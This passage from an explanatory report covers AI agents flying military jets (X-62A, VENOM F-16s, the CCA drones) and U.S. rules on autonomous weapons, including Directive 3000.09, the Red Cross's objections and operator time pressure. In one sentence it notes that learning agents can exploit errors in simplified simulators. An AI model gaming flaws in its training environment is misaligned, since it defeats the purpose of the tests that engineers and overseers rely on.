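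AIR also tries to improve the simulations. A detailed model of a radar or missile may be too slow for reinforcement learning. If it runs no faster than real time, a million hours of training would take one computer 114 years. A simplified model that runs a thousand times faster would take about six weeks but would contain more errors for an agent to exploit. DARPA therefore wants models that can estimate their own uncertainty and improve as more data arrives. An engineer could then see, for example, that a model is reliable for a distant target in clear air but not for one near the edge of a cloud.

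Recordings from HAVE HEAT could help build such a model of an infrared sensor, but DARPA does not appear to have announced that it is using them. Wang and Wu expect AIR to adopt the methods of Have Remy, but their expectation is weaker evidence than a published plan from DARPA would be.

Lockheed Martin won a $4.6 million AIR contract in 2024 to build fast models of aircraft, sensors and weapons. This gives the company a direct way to apply its X-62A experience to the programme. As of early December 2026, DARPA does not seem to have published any results from AIR flights.

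### The VENOM F-16s

Project VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-Gen Operations Mode) gives the Air Force more than one aircraft for testing agents. Engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida are adding software, hardware and instruments to six F-16s, which pilots call Vipers, so that agents can fly them with a pilot aboard.

With six jets, the Air Force can study problems that a single X-62A can only simulate, such as how two agents share targets when the link between them fails. Experiments also no longer all have to wait for the same aircraft. Unlike the X-62A, the F-16s cannot imitate other aircraft, so they are less suitable for testing an agent meant for a new drone design.

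VENOM's flight tests had begun by July 2026, but they are too recent to show whether methods from the X-62A work on other jets. An interesting first test would be to fly a VENOM F-16 with an agent trained for the X-62A. The two jets are similar enough that the agent might need little retraining, but the X-62A's extra software changes how that jet responds to commands. The Air Force does not appear to have announced such a test.

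### Collaborative combat aircraft and Vectis

The Air Force eventually wants hundreds or thousands of CCA drones. By late 2026 it had two prototypes flying, the YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. The YFQ-44A's missile shot followed tests with inert missiles that began earlier in the year. In July, the Air Force and General Atomics expected the YFQ-42A to fire a missile before the end of 2026.

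The Air Force chose the drones' mission software separately from the aircraft. This software decides what the drone should do next, such as searching an area or turning towards a target, while the flight controls keep the drone stable. Shield AI supplies the mission software for the YFQ-44A, and RTX's Collins Aerospace supplies it for the YFQ-42A. A government-owned set of interfaces is meant to let the Air Force replace one company's mission software with another's. In HAVE HOLIDAYS, the Test Pilot School tested a similar idea by adding an outside agent to the X-62A's open computer.

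Shield AI links the two programmes, since its agents had flown on the X-62A in Air Combat Evolution. The company could reuse its training tools, its software for connecting an agent to an aircraft, and what its engineers learned at Edwards. But the YFQ-44A does not necessarily carry a neural network from the dogfights. That network would have learned how an F-16 turns and loses speed, and the drone has a different airframe, sensors and mission.

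Officials describe the benefit of the April flights more modestly than some headlines do. Strafaccia said HAVE HEAT put the Test Pilot School in a position to "test advanced autonomy faster". Faster testing could help CCA even if the drones never use software from the X-62A.

Lockheed Martin has its own aircraft that could carry the software, a CCA design called Vectis that Skunk Works unveiled in September 2025. *Everything We Just Learned About The Vectis Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a tailless drone with an air inlet sunk into its body and an emphasis on surviving enemy defences. *Lockheed Martin's Ethos for Seamless, Cross-Platform Autonomy in Future Battlespaces* (Greet, 2026) sets out the company's aim of using the same basic software architecture on all its uncrewed vehicles, from small drones to large jets, ships and submarines. Someone who had learned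 to operate one vehicle could then move easily to another.

A common architecture would make it easier to install an agent on Vectis, but Lockheed Martin would probably still have to retrain the agent with a model of the new aircraft and its sensors. The company has not announced that an X-62A agent will fly Vectis. The clearest documented reuse of the company's work so far was of its Supermassive simulation engine, on the X-62A itself.

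## Who may decide to fire: rules and objections

Reports about AI-flown combat aircraft often treat four separate decisions as one: how to steer the aircraft, which object to track, whether to attack it, and when to release a weapon. Software can make any of these decisions while people make the rest. When an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone in December 2025, for example, an operator on a crewed aircraft held the authority to engage, regardless of how much of the flying the software did.

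In April 2026, the learned agent steered the X-62A to an intercept position. The infrared pod tracked the T-38, and the agent may have helped choose which warm spot to follow. Nobody had to decide whether to attack the T-38, and neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force reported a weapon release, real or simulated. A crew was aboard throughout. The flights are therefore evidence about steering and tracking. They did not test the choice of target, and an agent that steers perfectly could still choose the wrong one and fly into a firing position behind an airliner.

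### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The main American policy on who may decide to fire is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator is watching and can stop.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, guide the missile and choose when to fire. The directive's main distinction is therefore whether an operator or the weapon chooses the target.

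An operator may select a group instead of a single target, but it has to be a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. "Any fighter of this type" is too broad. Applied to air combat, the definitions work roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot picks one enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile | Pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| An operator picks a flight of four aircraft, and a drone chooses the order and timing of its shots | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
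| A drone patrols an area and attacks any aircraft of a listed type, while an operator can stop it | Software | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| The same drone has lost its link to the operator and continues to attack | Software | Autonomous |
| An agent flies an unarmed jet to an intercept position | Nobody | Outside the directive |

The last row fits the April flights because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, crewed or not. Locking on to the T-38 was also not "target selection", which the directive defines as identifying something to be engaged. On an armed jet, the same lock could count as target selection if no person confirmed that the warm spot was an enemy.

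*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that looking only at the aircraft or missile is out of date, because software elsewhere may combine the sensor data, pick the target and decide when to strike, leaving the drone to carry out the order. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat that software as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, since an operator who passes on a computer's choice without checking it has formally "selected" the target but hasn't made the decision.

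### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

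The phrase does not mean that a person must approve every shot, though many people read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a term that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain that term either. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to send a weapon, and then leave the individual attacks to software.

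That flexibility is practical because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a commander planning a strike may have days. But it also makes the rule hard to break. If two officers disagree about whether ten seconds of checking is "appropriate", the directive has no number or test to settle it.

### Reviews and exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

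Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to anything other than the target, and keeps each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Before fielding, the officials want trained operators, a legal review, a plan for monitoring the weapon in use, and evidence from realistic tests, including tests of how an enemy might interfere.

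A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission, targets or environment take it outside the earlier approval. This rule could be hard to apply to learned agents. Lockheed Martin's engineers could retrain the Have Remy agents overnight, and the directive calls for proof that autonomy software can be reprogrammed quickly. But it does not specify how much a neural network must change in retraining before the officials have to review it again.

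Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from attacks that are too sudden or too numerous for normal handling, as long as they engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones against materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

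A drone could qualify as a defensive system if it shoots down a missile heading for a crewed fighter, but not if it goes looking for enemy fighters. If an operator chooses the target, an armed drone could use an agent like the one from April without senior review of its autonomy, though it would still need ordinary testing and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

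Outsiders can't easily tell how well the review process works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported in October 2023 that officials would not identify any weapon that had been reviewed or was due for review. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for open reviews and few waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. Just Security concludes that the United States probably does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has never directly said so.

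In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the ten projects were not weapons and some were at an early stage, so the results do not show how often weapons programs fail to follow the directive. But the directive does require monitoring before an autonomous weapon is fielded. The office responsible for education on the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

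### A replacement that was due in September

The directive dated 25 January 2023 appears to be still in force. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Department of War's register, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the 2023 text in mid-August. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not seem to have published a replacement by early December.

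The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command and that people can monitor and correct, but its main purpose is to speed up adoption. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rushed revision. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text shortened testing, sped up fielding or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

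The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the Pentagon directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require systems that leave "ultimate human responsibility" with commanders and operators. The Pentagon, which can rewrite its directive by itself, would need Congress to change the law. But the wording would still be vague, and a person can be responsible for an attack without having had any real chance to prevent it.

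### Kendall's case and the Red Cross's objection

After flying in the X-62A in May 2024, Kendall said it would be a security risk for the United States not to have AI-flown combat aircraft. Copp reported that the Air Force was then planning more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed warplanes, with the first to operate by 2028.

Kendall said after landing that he would trust the AI with launch decisions under human oversight, which could describe two different arrangements. If a person has chosen the target and the software decides whether the shot is good enough to take, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the software also chooses the target while a person watches, the weapon is autonomous and would normally need the senior review.

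The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, objects to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software. Its May 2021 position on autonomous weapons starts with how they work. A person switches the weapon on, and it strikes when its sensors find something that matches a general target profile. The person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

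The Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or explain, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on where, for how long and in what situations they are used, with a person able to supervise them and switch them off. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of governments and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned for ethical reasons.

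A weapon that attacked only enemy fighters would probably fall under the Red Cross's limits rather than its ban on targeting people, because a fighter is a military object even with a pilot inside. Its ban on unpredictable weapons is a greater problem for learned agents. In Have Remy, an agent surprised its crew by rolling the wrong way and pushing the nose down. An attack would be unpredictable if the agent chose an unexpected target, but unexpected maneuvers do not make it unpredictable when a person has picked the target.

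### Too fast for a person to check

Even if the rules require human approval, operators in combat may not have time to check each target properly before approving an attack. Suppose one operator supervises six drones, and each sends a request to attack every 20 seconds. If a proper check takes 10 seconds, the operator can check only six of the 18 requests that arrive each minute.

The operator can let the other 12 wait, but then the drones lose chances to fire. Or the operator can approve all 18, spending just over three seconds on each. A person still presses the button, but a check that short is not worth much. Adding two operators would solve the problem in this example, but it would also reduce the savings in staff that make drones attractive.

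Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, among the common objections to software that supports military decisions. Another is action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. Both would make a hurried operator more likely to say yes. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports similar concerns from a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

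These objections concern software that proposes targets, so they do not apply directly to an agent that only steers. Human judgment can also fail under the same pressure without AI. In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had minutes to identify an airliner approaching over the Persian Gulf. They mistook it for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

One reply is to have a human decide earlier, when there is no rush. A commander could permit attacks on one kind of target, for ten minutes, in airspace known to be free of civilian flights. The directive's limits on time and area support this approach, and they are much easier to test than "appropriate" judgment.

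But the situation may change after the commander decides. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them individually. With aircraft, the question would arise sooner. Two fighters flying directly away from each other at 250 metres per second each are 30 kilometres apart after a minute, and another aircraft may have flown in between. Advance limits are most convincing when the area is small, the time is short and nothing else there resembles the target.

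Another reply is to keep a person in charge of each attack and automate everything else. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission but in practice leave the final decision to an operator. How well this works in air combat depends on distance. Two jets that start 80 kilometres apart and close at 600 metres per second take 133 seconds to meet. A 10-second check uses up 6 kilometres of that distance, which is a significant loss but often an acceptable one. In a close dogfight, a chance to shoot may last a second or two, so a person would have to approve the target beforehand.

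Supporters of faster adoption answer that an enemy may not wait. NSPM-11 accuses America's rivals of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can choose and attack targets without an operator. Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

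The enemy's speed is a serious reason to accept some risk, but it is not evidence that software chooses targets well. Drones that quickly shoot down the wrong aircraft help the enemy. Much of the advantage in speed comes from flying, which the X-62A's agents have practised. An agent can dodge a missile without deciding to kill anyone. If an operator approves a particular enemy aircraft as a target early, the agent can do the rapid manoeuvring and time the shot, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. The enemy's speed is a better argument for automating those tasks than for automating the choice of target.

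### Trust is not reliability

The sensor readings from Air Combat Evolution's L-29 flights may reveal more about pilots' trust than a questionnaire would, because a pilot who says the software is fine but keeps looking up to check on it doesn't fully trust it. DARPA's announcements describe the method but do not appear to give trust scores or the number of pilots tested, so they don't show how much trust the programme built.

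A large increase would in any case be a finding about the pilots. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 5 per cent of engagements, and a wary pilot catches 90 per cent of those errors. One engagement in 200 then ends with an uncaught error. Now suppose that engineers cut the agent's error rate to 2 per cent, and the pilot relaxes and catches only half. Uncaught errors rise to one in 100. The agent is better and the pilot trusts it more, yet the two together are twice as dangerous. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

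A useful test would measure whether pilots rely on an agent where it performs well and step in where it performs badly. Researchers would need data on the agent's errors and the pilot's reactions from the same flights. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force has published such data for Have Remy or HAVE HEAT.

Skunk Works argues that pilots should help shape the agents they will fly with. Its head, OJ Sanchez, told reporters that people will have to become comfortable working alongside AI, and "that takes trust, just like a human-to-human relationship", according to Defense One. In Have Remy, pilots helped train the agents and had a chance to see how they might help in a future fight. Sanchez expected the results to be useful for uncrewed aircraft and as one of several tools for pilots in the cockpit.

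Pilots can improve an agent. They know which situations matter, can spot a manoeuvre in the simulator that would be foolish in a real fight, and can tell engineers when an agent is hard to work with. A pilot who dislikes being thrown against the straps could ask for a penalty on negative g, which would make the agent's next move easier to anticipate.

But people may also trust an agent more simply because they helped make it. Lockheed Martin, which hopes to sell such systems, benefits from that trust whether or not the agent is reliable. A fairer test would give the finished agent to pilots who had no part in training it, include some runs in which it is likely to fail, and record whether they notice the failures in time.
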